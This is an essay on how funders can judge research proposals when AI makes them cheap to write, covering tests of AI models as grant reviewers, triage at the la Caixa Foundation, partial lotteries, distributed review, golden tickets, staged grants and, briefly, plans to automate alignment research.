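When ideas are plentiful and tests are slow, it helps to find out early which ideas will fail. Suppose one idea in ten works and each takes 100 hours to try. Each success then takes 1,000 hours on average. If better reading of proposals raised the success rate to 15%, that would fall to 667 hours. If instead the researchers always tried the riskiest step first, and this exposed half of the failures after 10 hours, it would fall to 595 hours, with the success rate still at 10%. A reader who can identify the riskiest step in a proposal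 can help researchers both choose ideas and decide what to test first.

### Four questions for one pitch

Suppose one of the laboratory's forty pitches proposes "Harmonic Echo Verification", a way to catch dangerous errors in machine-translated hospital leaflets. The system will translate each leaflet into the patient's language and back into English, calculate a "harmonic divergence score" between the two English versions, and flag leaflets with high scores. Bilingual nurses will check 5,000 leaflets in ten languages. The team will use bootstrap resampling "for robustness" and finish in six months. The pitch is well written and addresses a problem that matters.

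The hardest step is getting nurses to check the leaflets, though the pitch gives most of its space to the score. At ten minutes a leaflet, the nurses would need over 800 hours, and the pitch doesn't explain who would recruit or pay them. If the team replaces them with automatic scoring, as happened to six of the AI ideas in the execution study, the project loses its only evidence that flagged leaflets contain errors.

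As written, no result would change the plan. Yet the method has an obvious way to fail, because translating the text back can hide an error. If the translation leaves the English word "once" in a Spanish leaflet, a patient may read it as the Spanish word for eleven, but the return translation may still contain "once", and the error would go unnoticed. The team could try the method on 100 leaflets with known errors and agree to stop if it misses more than a third. Applicants who use AI may need prompting to say what result would change their plan, since Bao and colleagues found that all 26 models they tested were less likely than scientists to propose that an effect doesn't exist.

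Searching for "harmonic echo" would probably not turn up the nearest prior work. In plain words, the method is to translate a text into another language and back, then compare the result with the original. Translators have long known this as back-translation, and the applicant should say what the new score adds to it.

The pitch needs to compare its score with a simpler method, since a bilingual model could just read both versions of a leaflet and list the errors. It should also explain why it covers ten languages and not just the two that most of the hospital's patients speak. Bootstrap resampling estimates how much a result might vary by chance, and it can't make a poor score robust. It is more useful to ask what the resampling is for than to treat the phrase as a sign of AI authorship, as one of Liu and colleagues' reviewers might have done.

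The laboratory might reply by offering two weeks to test 100 leaflets in two languages against the simpler method. An applicant could have a model write the answers to all four questions, but good answers name an earlier paper the reader can look up and a result that should end the project. None of these experiments tested whether reviewers who ask such questions choose better projects. A laboratory that uses these questions should keep the answers and later compare them with how the projects turned out.

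## Using AI models as reviewers

Asking such questions of every proposal takes time, and reviewers are scarce. About nine in ten people decline when UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) asks them for a review, according to Sandström and Thelwall's *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026). Some funders are therefore trying AI reviewers, which are AI models that score, rank or criticise proposals.

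A model can check whether a proposal is eligible, for example whether the budget is within the limit and the form is complete. It can also do triage, picking out proposals that look too weak for a full review. Other uses are listing a proposal's flaws, scoring it, and ranking it against others. Mistakes are easier for a person to catch in some of these jobs than in others. A reviewer can check a claim that the timeline runs past the end of the grant by looking at the timeline, but there is no similar way to check a score of 4 out of 6.

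### Triage at the la Caixa Foundation

The best-documented example of triage is at the la Caixa Foundation, a large Spanish charity whose health programme receives 500 to 700 applications a year and has funded roughly 5–7% of them. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which uses three small language models, rather than a chatbot, to sort proposals into classes. The models were trained on the full text of earlier applications, without personal data, and on reviewers' scores for those applications. For the 2023 call, the bottom class meant a score below 5.54 out of 8.

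1. Each model classifies the application separately. Unless all three put it in the bottom class, it goes to full peer review.
2. If all three do, two experts who have served on the programme's selection committees read it quickly, knowing that the AI has flagged it.
3. If either expert has a reasonable doubt, the application goes to full review after all. The foundation rejects it only if both experts agree with the AI.

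In 2022 the foundation ran this procedure alongside its normal review without acting on the results. The models flagged 116 of 546 applications and the experts reinstated 30, so the foundation would have rejected 86. One of those 86 won funding in the normal process. With a success rate of 5%, rejecting 86 applications at random would have eliminated about four that won funding, so the triage probably did better than chance. The funded project that the triage would have rejected was unlike those that usually win, and the reviewers in the normal process had also disagreed about it.

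The quick human reading is not a very strong safeguard. The experts also read some applications the AI had not flagged, and they would have rejected one that later won funding.

When the foundation used the system for real in 2023, the models flagged 98 of 493 applications. The experts put 35 of these back in the competition, none of which won funding, and the foundation rejected the other 63. Nobody knows whether any of the 63 would have won, because they never had a full review. Rejecting them early avoided roughly 190 to 250 full reviews, at three or four per application, but required 196 quick ones. The triage saves effort only if a quick review takes much less time than a full one. Many of the experts in the trial doubted that it was worthwhile for a programme of this size.

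Mistakes could also reinforce themselves. The foundation plans to retrain the models every year, using rejected applications as examples of the bottom class. If both experts wrongly reject an unusual proposal, the models will learn to flag others like it. Sending a few randomly chosen flagged applications to full review each year would reveal such errors.

Rejection at this stage now has harsher consequences for applicants. Under the la Caixa Foundation's *Rules for Participation* for 2025, applicants could not appeal but could apply again the next year. Under its *2027 Call*, anyone who led a proposal that failed this check in 2026 cannot lead one in 2027. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues had recommended an appeals process, partly because the experts read the flagged applications only superficially.

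The British funder CRANE used AI to reject half of the applications to a UKRI-funded cybersecurity call before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash, CRANE said it would look at all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). By comparison, La Caixa's system rejected only 13% of applications in 2023, and two people had read each of them.

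### How closely models match human scores

To test whether models could do more than triage, Sandström and Thelwall used 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994, which are public under Swedish law. Six models read each proposal five times and scored the research question, the methods and the applicant's competence. The researchers compared the models' rankings with the experts' using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.22. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, reached 0.33 when it read only titles and summaries and 0.24 when it read the full proposals. For the 26 proposals that two expert panels had scored, the correlation between the panels was 0.62.

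In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on 2,267 applications to four British funding calls from 2023, two in the social sciences and two in engineering and the physical sciences. Gemma 3 27B again did best among six models. The researchers averaged ten of its scores for each proposal, each produced with slightly different instructions.

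Gemma's correlation with the average reviewer score was 0.26, higher than the average correlation between two individual reviewers (0.24). But this comparison favors Gemma, because an average is less noisy than one person's score. Gemma's correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19. If the reviewers' average is right, someone using Gemma's scores would pick the better of two proposals 57–61% of the time.

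Gemma did worse at matching the scores of the panel members who assessed the shortlisted proposals. Its scores had a correlation of 0.14 with an individual member's, compared with 0.38 between members. But panel members see the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so some of their agreement probably comes from having read the same reviews.

Disagreement between reviewers limits how well any model can do in such a test. As with true merit, the ceiling is the square root of the reliability, which here is 0.242 for one reviewer. Even a model that perfectly reproduced the consensus, meaning the average score of a very large number of reviewers, would correlate with a single reviewer at only √0.242 ≈ 0.49. Gemma's unrounded correlation with individual reviewers was 0.186, which gives

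correlation of Gemma with the consensus = 0.186 / √0.242 ≈ 0.38

The same figures show roughly what would happen if a funder replaced a reviewer with Gemma. The table assumes the funder puts all scores on the same scale and weights them equally.

| Who scores the proposal | Correlation with the consensus |
|---|---|
| Gemma alone | 0.38 |
| One reviewer | 0.49 |
| Two reviewers | 0.62 |
| Two reviewers and Gemma | 0.66 |
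| Three reviewers | 0.70 |

If a funder uses two reviewers instead of three, adding Gemma recovers about half of what the funder loses. That could be worthwhile if a third reviewer is hard to find.

Stronger models may well do better. UKRI required the researchers to work offline in a secure system, so they could use only models that they could download and run there. Gemma 3 27B is far behind the best models of late 2026. It also read only two sections of each application, whereas the human reviewers had the full application.

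A model could match the consensus perfectly and still not be able to recognise good research. In 1997, Wennerås and Wold studied the fellowship competition that the Swedish applications came from, and found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores. A model that matched those scores exactly would also have matched the bias.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general version of this argument, mainly about conference papers. Nobody has checked past reviews against a verified standard of novelty or importance, because none exists when reviewers make their decisions. A model trained on those reviews therefore has no such standard to learn from, and testing the model against them doesn't compare it with one either. The scores can still be useful, but a funder would learn more by also comparing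 them with how funded projects turned out.

### Faults planted in real proposals

A test with planted faults avoids this problem because the researchers know what is wrong with each proposal. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) took six real computer science proposals to a British funder and made 42 kinds of damaging change, one at a time. For example, they inflated budgets, replaced key staff, compressed timelines and deleted the explanations of acronyms. They altered the funder's call to test whether a model noticed that a proposal fit it poorly.

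OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that can run offline, then reviewed the proposals in three ways. It read the whole proposal at once, took it in groups of related sections, or played a "council" of five reviewers with different priorities, including a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic. Three other models decided whether each review had criticised the planted fault or an obvious consequence of it. In a sample of 50 reviews, two of these three models agreed with a human judge every time.

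The reviews caught only about 21% of the faults overall. These are the shares that they clearly identified:

| Type of fault | Whole proposal at once | Section by section |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the call | 35% | 53% |
| Funding | 26% | 36% |
| Impact | 4% | 30% |
| Timeline | 21% | 27% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% |
| Team's competence | 7% | 11% |

The council did no better than a single reading of the whole proposal, despite using much more computing. Reading section by section also made the scores more consistent. About half of the variation in the section-by-section scores reflected differences between the versions of the proposals, compared with 14% for the single reading and 11% for the council. Most of the rest came from the model giving different scores to the same text.

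None of the reviews pointed out the unexplained acronyms. Thorne and colleagues suggest that models use context to fill in missing information, so they don't identify the gap as a flaw. This is a serious weakness in a reviewer, since a vague methods section can hide that the applicant hasn't worked out what to do.

Human reviewers in the study weren't given the same planted faults to find, so we can't conclude that people would have caught far more. A busy reviewer might also miss a replaced staff member. The proposals all came from one university, and a larger model might find more faults. Still, a funder shouldn't treat a clean report from such a system as evidence that a proposal has no serious flaws.

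### Biases and how to test for them

AI reviewers may prefer text written by AI. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, AI reviewers scored AI-drafted plans nearly a point higher than human-written plans that scientists had rated equally good.

A funder can test whether an AI reviewer rewards style by including human-written proposals that experts consider strong as controls. If the reviewer ranks these controls below weaker AI-written proposals, it is probably rewarding style. A more direct test is to have a model reword each control without changing the research. If someone has checked that the content stayed the same, any consistent rise in the score must come from the wording.

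When a model compares two proposals, its choice can depend on which it reads first. A funder can address this by having the model make every comparison twice, with the order swapped. Suppose a model compares 100 pairs in both orders and chooses the proposal it read first in 120 of the 200 comparisons. If order had no effect, that number would be exactly 100, so the model's choice must have changed with the order for at least 20 pairs. The funder can treat the pairs where the choice changed as ties or give them to a person. A model that scores a long list of proposals at once needs a similar test, with the list shuffled several times.

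AI reviewers may also give too much credit for fit with the call for proposals. In Thorne and colleagues' test, the model was best at checking fit and mostly missed faults in the team's competence and the clarity of the text. An applicant can easily have a model repeat the call's aims in every section. A funder could test for this by planting a flaw in a proposal's methods and adding sentences that echo the call. If the score goes up, the reviewer is rewarding the echo more than it penalises the flaw.

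Planting faults in proposals is a useful test of an AI reviewer only if it also reviews the unaltered originals. Otherwise, a model that flags a budget problem in every proposal would appear to catch every planted budget fault.

The hardest failure to detect is a blind spot that the writer and the reviewer share. If a model leaves a step out of an argument because it takes that step for granted, a similar model may make the same assumption and miss the gap. In the Swedish data, scores from different developers' models correlated at 0.34 with each other but only 0.22 with the experts' scores. Noise in the expert scores explains some of that difference, but the models also seem to share ways of judging that the experts don't.

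Using a reviewer model from a different developer than the model that wrote the proposal should help, and it at least prevents a model from judging its own output. But it does not give the funder a fully independent opinion, and agreement between two models should count for less than agreement between two people. Giving one model several roles seems to help even less, judging by the failure of Thorne and colleagues' council. Only human experts or actual results can reveal a mistake that all the models make.

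### When reviewers see the AI's opinion first

Keeping a person in charge doesn't guarantee an independent judgement. *SAGE* (Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides a foundation's criteria into 228 small checks and cites evidence from the application for each. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the system's overall scores for 35 applications agreed with the original reviewers' at 0.29. The foundation's reviewers then read the system's drafts and scored the same applications again, one criterion at a time, and their agreement with the system was 0.58.

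The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is for whole applications and the other for single criteria. But on the four criteria that every original reviewer had used, agreement had been only 0.29 to 0.42. A simpler AI system, whose output the reviewers had not seen, agreed with their new scores at 0.33. Varapaev and colleagues take this as support for their more detailed method, but the reviewers could equally have moved their scores towards the ones they were shown.

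La Caixa's experts raised the same worry about knowing that an algorithm had already flagged the applications they read. The foundation answers that wrongly rejecting a good proposal is worse than sending a weak one to review, so experts should send an application to review when in doubt. For scoring, a simple precaution is to record the human score before showing the reviewer what the AI wrote.

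### Should funders use AI reviewers?

The main argument for AI review is the number of applications. A model can read every proposal in a call on the same day, which no human reviewer can. Thorne and colleagues report that UKRI's award rate has fallen from 36% to 19% since 2017 and that major schemes often take more than 18 months to reach a decision. Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026) reports that UKRI expects AI, limits on demand and changes to peer review to help its panels decide faster.

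Consistency is a fairly weak argument for using AI models as reviewers. A model can apply the same instructions to every proposal, but in Thorne and colleagues' test, scores from single readings varied almost as much between repeated readings of the same text as they did overall. A funder can reduce this variation by averaging several readings, but a consistent model still applies the same bias to every proposal, whereas the biases of different human reviewers partly cancel out.

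Confidentiality is a more immediate objection. Proposals contain unpublished ideas, and a reviewer who pastes a proposal into a public chatbot gives it to an outside company. A funder can avoid this by running a model on its own computers, as in the British studies. That rules out the strongest models, unless their developers agree to terms that protect the applicants.

Responsibility for funding decisions is also less clear when a model reviews the proposals. Thelwall and colleagues note that UKRI designs the process but largely leaves the outcome to the academics on its panels. If a model replaces those academics, responsibility moves to the funder, which then has to monitor the model for bias and explain its decisions. They also warn that a commercial model could reflect its developer's political priorities and so influence which sensitive topics get funded. European data protection law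 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues cite this as a reason for having experts check every flagged application.

Funders have restricted AI use much more tightly for individual reviewers than for applicants. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report that NIH and the Australian Research Council prohibited reviewers from using generative AI to analyse proposals or write reviews, citing errors, confidentiality and bias. A group of British funders also agreed to keep generative AI out of peer review. In 2026 Thorne and colleagues described the British ban as still in force and argued that letting applicants but not reviewers use AI risks either worse reviews or longer waits. But a funder can ban reviewers from pasting proposals into chatbots and still run a tested model itself on a secure system. It can measure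 that model's errors, which it can't do for whatever AI its reviewers might use privately.

The objection most likely to grow is that applicants will write for the AI reviewer. Applicants who know or can guess which model a funder uses can have an agent revise a proposal until a similar model gives it a high score. The damage depends on how the funder uses the score. In la Caixa's triage, a proposal tuned to the models gains only a full review by people, but tuning could win a grant where a model's score decides who gets the money.

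For this reason, model scores may be a poor way to break ties, which Sandström and Thelwall suggest as a possible use. The scores identified the better of two proposals 57–61% of the time, slightly better than chance, and this was on applications from 2023, when applicants had no reason to tailor their proposals to Gemma.

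## Choosing what to fund when proposals look alike

Kolarz (2026) says in *The time has come for big changes to improve research funding* that AI drafting may lift most proposals into the upper middle of the quality range, where peer review tends to give arbitrary results. Funders would then need to choose by something other than the proposal text.

### The applicant's record

At the June 2026 seminar, Rees argued that funders should evaluate what AI agents can't simulate, Times Higher Education reports. An agent can't give its user a history of having finished a long experiment, though it can write a convincing plan for one in minutes. Rees and Wilsdon want funders to look at the whole research team and its past and current work. The magazine reports that they would also have AI tools profile each candidate's publications, collaborations, methods and career, and shortlist people whose record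 fits the claims in their application.

An applicant's track record is quick to check, and reviewers agree about it more than they agree about projects. But it misses much of what reviewers learn from the proposal itself, and it will probably become less informative as AI helps people publish more papers.

The main objection is that the money would go to people who already have it. Bornmann and Schweiger (2025), in *Reforming research funding*, list this cumulative advantage as one of the existing faults of competitive funding. Suppose 100 equally good researchers compete for 20 grants a year, and reviewers give last year's winners twice the chance of everyone else. In the second year, each previous winner has a 33% chance and everyone else has 17%, even though the first year's winners were only luckier.

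RoRI warns that such a system could disadvantage early-career researchers, under-represented groups, less prestigious institutions and new fields. Rees would judge a track record against the applicant's career stage, which helps someone five years into a career more than someone just starting. People who pitch for a laboratory's fellowship will often have hardly any track record.

### Interviews

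From October 2026, UKRI is using in-person checks, such as interviews, for higher-risk awards where it wants more assurance. Academica's *Adapting research grant applications to reduce applicant agentic AI use* reports that Rees and Wilsdon also recommend interviews.

An interview mainly tests whether applicants understand their own plan. The most useful questions are ones the proposal doesn't answer, such as what the team would do if the main dataset were half the expected size. An applicant who had a model write the methods section and never thought it through will struggle to answer, while one who writes badly but knows the subject may do well. Interviews can therefore recover some of the information about knowledge and effort that writing used to provide. They are a weaker test of whether the idea is good, because a well-prepared applicant can defend a hopeless project. They also work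 better in person, since an applicant on a video call could read a model's answers off the screen.

UKRI's announcement cites no evidence on how well interviews identify good research. Interviewers presumably disagree about applicants as much as reviewers disagree about proposals, so it seems safer to use an interview to check for specific problems than to produce another score.

The time interviews take limits how many applicants a funder can interview. If the laboratory's two senior researchers both spent half an hour with each of the forty applicants, they would spend a combined 40 hours, compared with 10 hours for ten finalists. A public funder with thousands of applications can interview only a shortlist, which it usually draws up from the written proposals. Interviews also put nervous people and those who speak English badly at a disadvantage, and some of these people gain the most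 from AI help with writing.

### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers sort the proposals and the funder draws lots among those the reviewers can't separate. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, argued that this would reduce bias and make grant holders more diverse. New Zealand's Health Research Council had already started drawing lots in 2013. Rushforth, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Assessment*, surveyed 50 public funders and found that partial randomisation was still among the changes to peer review that they used least.

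The funder has to decide which proposals enter the draw. Many funders just set a quality threshold and draw from everything above it. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) instead tries to work out which proposals its reviewers couldn't tell apart. It has had the option of drawing lots at the funding line since 2021, according to SNSF's *Evaluation enhanced and standardised*. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, describe the method:

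1. A statistical model treats each score as the sum of the overall average, the proposal's quality, the reviewer's harshness or leniency, and noise.
2. From the model, the funder calculates the probability that each proposal is worse than each of the others. A proposal's expected rank is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. If proposal A has a 30% chance of being worse than B and a 10% chance of being worse than C, its expected rank is 1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.4.
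3. The funder also calculates a 50% credible interval for each proposal, which is a range that has an even chance of containing its true rank.
4. If there is money for seven proposals, the expected rank of the seventh-best becomes the provisional funding line.
5. The funder supports proposals whose whole interval is better than the line and rejects those whose whole interval is worse. If it can't afford all the proposals whose intervals include the line, it draws lots among them.

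Heyard and colleagues applied the method to a fellowship round from February 2020. The medicine panel had 14 proposals left to discuss and money for seven. The method would have funded five outright and chosen two of the next four by lottery. In science and engineering, it would have funded four of 18 outright and chosen two of the next four by lottery. The other three panels would not have needed a lottery, so chance would have decided only four of 32 awards.

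That number is small partly because the SNSF used a 50% interval, which Heyard and colleagues call a "political choice" to keep the draws small, since lotteries are controversial. A 95% interval would have put more proposals into the draw. The intervals were also narrower because the panels had 14 to 29 members, most of whom scored every proposal. A funder with three reviewers per proposal would get much wider intervals.

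Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, point out a problem with the reasoning behind this method. If the statistical model is right, funding the proposals with the highest estimated quality does at least as well on average as drawing lots. So a funder that trusts its model can't justify a lottery by saying that the lottery selects better research.

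Their own justification is that a lottery protects against the worst case. If two proposals compete for one grant and the reviewers can't tell which is better, always choosing the first could mean choosing the worse one every time. Tossing a coin picks the better one half the time, whichever it is. A lottery also saves the panel from spending an hour on a difference of a tenth of a point, and it makes the panel's biases matter less near the funding line.

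But a lottery creates new lines at the edges of the draw. In simulations with scores from two machine-learning conferences, changing one review by one point could change a paper's chance of selection by more than 0.3 under existing designs, including the Swiss one. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, propose making the chance rise gradually with the score:

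chance of funding = w × score + b, with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1

The funder chooses the slope w, then sets b so that the chances add up to the number of grants. With two grants, w = 2 and four proposals scoring 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, b is −0.6 and the chances are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. If the second proposal's score rises to 0.45, its chance rises to 0.25. A steeper slope makes the result more like ordinary ranking, and a flatter one makes it more like a pure lottery. This method seems fairer than a draw in which a small change in score can cause a large jump in the chance of funding, but Goldberg and colleagues haven't tested how reviewers or applicants would react.

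The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has used a lottery for its Small Research Grants since 2022. Its Fellows check whether each application meets a quality threshold, and the Academy draws lots among the roughly 60% that do. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of award holders. Their share of awards stayed two percentage points below their share of applications, so most of the gain came from more of them applying, not from better odds in the draw.

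Applications rose from about 600 to over 1,100 in the latest round. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowships and estimated that the lottery brought in about 500 more applicants a year. The Academy was pleased with the increase, but it would be a serious problem for a funder that already has too many applications. We don't yet know whether the research is any better or worse, and the Academy extended the trial to 2028 partly to find out.

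If AI makes applications take very little effort, a threshold lottery could receive many more of them. With 1,000 applications, a 60% pass rate and 100 grants, an applicant who passes has about a 17% chance of funding. If applications triple and 95% of them pass, that chance falls to 3.5%, and the threshold filters out very little. Someone who submits ten proposals can also get ten entries in the draw, so a lottery needs a limit on applications per person.

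### Applicants as reviewers

In distributed peer review, each applicant to a call must also review some of the other applications. If each applicant reviews five, each proposal gets five reviews on average, whether the funder receives 100 applications or 10,000. This is the only method here in which reviewing capacity grows automatically with demand.

UKRI's pilot cut the time from submission deadline to decision by 53–65%, according to Times Higher Education. Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age* reports that the pilot covered only one funding opportunity and that some survey respondents suspected the method would produce bad reviewers. UKRI now plans to use the method for more calls that attract many applications.

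*Applicants as reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Germany's Volkswagen Foundation. The foundation put 140 proposals for humanities and cultural research through both a conventional panel and distributed review, in which 323 applicants each reviewed four or five proposals. The applicants chose ten proposals and the panel chose eleven, but only three were the same. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 0.8 proposals on average, so the two processes agreed a little more than they would have by chance.

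The applicants' choices also depended heavily on which reviews were counted. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the reviews, an average of only 5.5 of the ten winners won again. Differences between proposals accounted for 8.9% of the variance in scores, which suggests that a single review had a reliability of about 0.09. Each proposal had roughly ten reviews, and the Spearman–Brown formula puts their combined reliability at about 0.49. Ten applicants therefore seem to have been about as reliable as three or four typical reviewers from the larger studies, though reviewers may find it unusually hard to agree on scores in an interdisciplinary humanities call. Nobody knows whether the panel or the applicants chose the better research.

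RoRI's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes* reports that the average reviewer spent about 60% less time reviewing than a panel member did, while each proposal got at least three times as much attention in total. So the foundation saved its panel's time partly by using much more of the applicants' time. Most applicants accepted this, and even among those who didn't win, 60% felt positive about taking part again.

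When applicants score each other's proposals, they can improve their own chances by marking down strong rivals. The incentive is largest in small funding calls. Pushing one rival below the funding cutoff opens up one of 100 places when 1,000 people compete for 100 grants, but one of two places when 20 people compete for two. The Volkswagen Foundation limited the damage from any one hostile review by ranking proposals by a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme scores before averaging. This doesn't help much if several applicants agree to praise each other.

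A stricter remedy is a scoring rule that prevents applicants' reviews from affecting their own chances. The simplest such rule splits the applicants into two groups, gives each group a fixed number of grants, and has each review only the other's proposals. But if most of the best proposals happen to fall in one group, some of them lose to weaker ones in the other. *Catch Me if I Can* (2020) also notes that reviewers may put in less effort under such a rule, so it can make funding decisions less accurate if the applicants would have reviewed honestly anyway.

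Another problem is that applicants who have a model write their proposals can have it write the five reviews too. If they do the reviews themselves, each application again takes hours of work. At two hours per review, someone who submitted ten proposals would owe 100 hours of reviewing. But if models write the reviews, the funder has in effect switched to AI reviewers without choosing or testing them.

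### Golden tickets

Some funders worry that averaging reviewers' scores favours proposals nobody objects to over proposals that one reviewer loves. A golden ticket lets a single reviewer push through a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer in one of its programmes a golden ticket since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation proposes trials in its budget request for 2027.

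Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tests the idea's assumption that one reviewer's enthusiasm contains information that is lost when scores are averaged. No funder has published the data for a direct test, so Wang used 10,625 papers that the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang imagined that each year's conference had room for 10% more papers than it accepted, filled the extra places with rejected papers using several different rules, and compared how often other researchers later cited the papers each rule selected.

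The rule that stands in for a golden ticket picks papers with the largest gap between their highest and second-highest scores, after adjusting for average score and number of reviewers. A paper with scores of 8, 3, 3 and 3 would do well under this rule, but would lose to one with four 5s under the runner-up rule, which takes the highest averages. The table shows the gain over choosing rejected papers at random, in citation percentiles within each year.

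| Rule for filling the extra places | Gain over a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | 5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement in either direction | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One unusually enthusiastic reviewer | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

The runners-up beat the papers with one enthusiastic supporter by 7.75 percentile points. Wang separately matched rejected papers that had the same average score but differed in whether any reviewer had scored them above the estimated acceptance line. Having such a reviewer made almost no difference to citations.

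The result depends on lopsided scores being a good stand-in for a reviewer's decision to use a ticket, but a reviewer with only one ticket would probably save it for an exceptional case and might know things the scores don't show. Wang could find citation records for only about 70% of the rejected papers. The papers also reported finished work, unlike proposals. Most importantly, supporters of golden tickets hope for rare breakthroughs, which an average citation percentile could miss.

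The second row of the table suggests that a reviewer who used a ticket on their favourite paper might do nearly as well as the average. But such papers tend to have high averages anyway, and their advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for that. On current evidence, a funder with money for a few more awards should probably fund the next proposals in its ranking. If it wants to try tickets, it could split the extra awards between the two methods and compare the results. Tickets cost almost nothing to run, but they favour applicants with a champion on the panel, who may be those whose work a panel member already knows.

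### Staged grants and preregistration

A funder can also postpone most of the decision with a staged grant, which pays for a small first piece of work and leaves the rest to be decided after the results are in. Times Higher Education reports that under its new strategy, UKRI will make more use of review stages to check whether continued support is the best use of public money. Staged grants address a weakness in the execution study by Si and colleagues, where reviewers who saw only the ideas had to guess whether the method would work.

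Suppose a funder has £1 million and can't tell its proposals apart, but one in ten would succeed. Ten full grants of £100,000 would produce one success on average. The funder could instead pay for 40 pilots at £10,000 each, which leaves enough for six full grants. If 80% of the projects that would succeed pass the pilot and 20% of the others do, about 31% of those that pass would succeed, and six full grants would produce about 1.8 successes. But if pilot results don't predict success, the six grants would produce only 0.6 successes on average.

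Whether staging is worthwhile therefore depends on how much funders can learn from a short, cheap test, which varies widely between fields. Theoretical work and long field studies may have nothing to show after three months. Researchers may also choose safe projects to be sure of an early result. Wang points out that the clearest case of a funding rule leading to more outstanding research is a programme that accepted failures and gave people a long time to succeed. This is a reason not to make every project pass frequent tests. Staging also makes hiring hard, because few people will move for a three-month contract.

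Preregistration lets funders decide after researchers have planned a study in detail but before they collect data. In a registered report, a journal reviews the hypotheses, methods and planned analyses, and promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. Bornmann and Schweiger propose that funders support studies that have passed this review. A funder could pay for every accepted plan automatically, review plans jointly with the journal, issue vouchers to the researchers, draw lots among accepted plans, or let researchers vote.

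This would save funders from reviewing the methods a second time, and unfunded applicants would still have a published plan. It suits studies that test a definite hypothesis. Bornmann and Schweiger acknowledge that it fits poorly with large projects and with work whose main product isn't a paper, such as software. It would also be hard to use for exploratory research, where the next step depends on the last result. Their article proposes the idea but doesn't report a trial of it.

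A detailed protocol is probably harder to fake than a general proposal because it has to specify particular measurements and analyses. But it is still text, and models are getting better at writing protocols. A funder could combine a protocol with a pilot by having applicants write down, before the pilot starts, what result would end the project, because otherwise almost any result can look like a reason to continue.

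### What still works if proposals cost nothing to write

| Method | What it uses besides the proposal | If writing a proposal costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | Past work | Still works for established researchers, but says little about newcomers |
| Interview | Live answers | Still works, but only for a shortlist |
| Threshold lottery | Chance | The threshold filters out little, and entries need a limit |
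| Distributed review | Applicants' time | Capacity keeps up if people do their own reviews |
| Golden ticket | One reviewer's enthusiasm | The reviewer is still judging the text |
| Staged grant | Early results | Still works if a cheap test is informative |
| Preregistration | A journal's review of the plan | Plans become cheap too, and journals have more to review |

Interviews and staged grants remain the most reliable methods because a polished proposal doesn't help an applicant much in either. But their cost rises with every applicant the funder considers. A funder with 3,000 applications can't interview every applicant or pay for a pilot of every project, so it first has to shorten the list another way.

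A funder could draw lots before reviewing any proposals. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) studied a German scheme that moved its lottery ahead of peer review, and found that the change was associated with a lower estimated cost and more women. A funder that drew 300 of its 3,000 applications would have time to read each one carefully and interview the most promising applicants. But it would also discard 90% of the best proposals unread, so an early draw makes sense only if reviewers can no longer pick out the best proposals from the full pile.

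## Why alignment agendas are hard to check

Interviews and staged grants remain the most useful ways to judge proposals when writing one takes no effort, but both help less when an AI system proposes research on AI alignment. In an interview, a capable model can answer questions fluently about almost any plan, including a bad one. Staged grants depend on early results, which in alignment often don't measure what the research is supposed to achieve. Laboratories may still have to judge such proposals, because some researchers want AI systems to do most of the work on alignment.

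### The plan to automate alignment research

In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, argued that people could build an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to speed up alignment research, then use it to work out how to align more capable systems. They wouldn't have to solve the whole alignment problem themselves, and would spend most of their time evaluating ideas. Leike asked what the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future language model would look like, or the best of a million.

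OpenAI adopted a version of this plan in 2023. It promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a new team led by Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, as Zvi Mowshowitz described in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023). Within four years, the team would build a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem, according to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment but didn't see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier.

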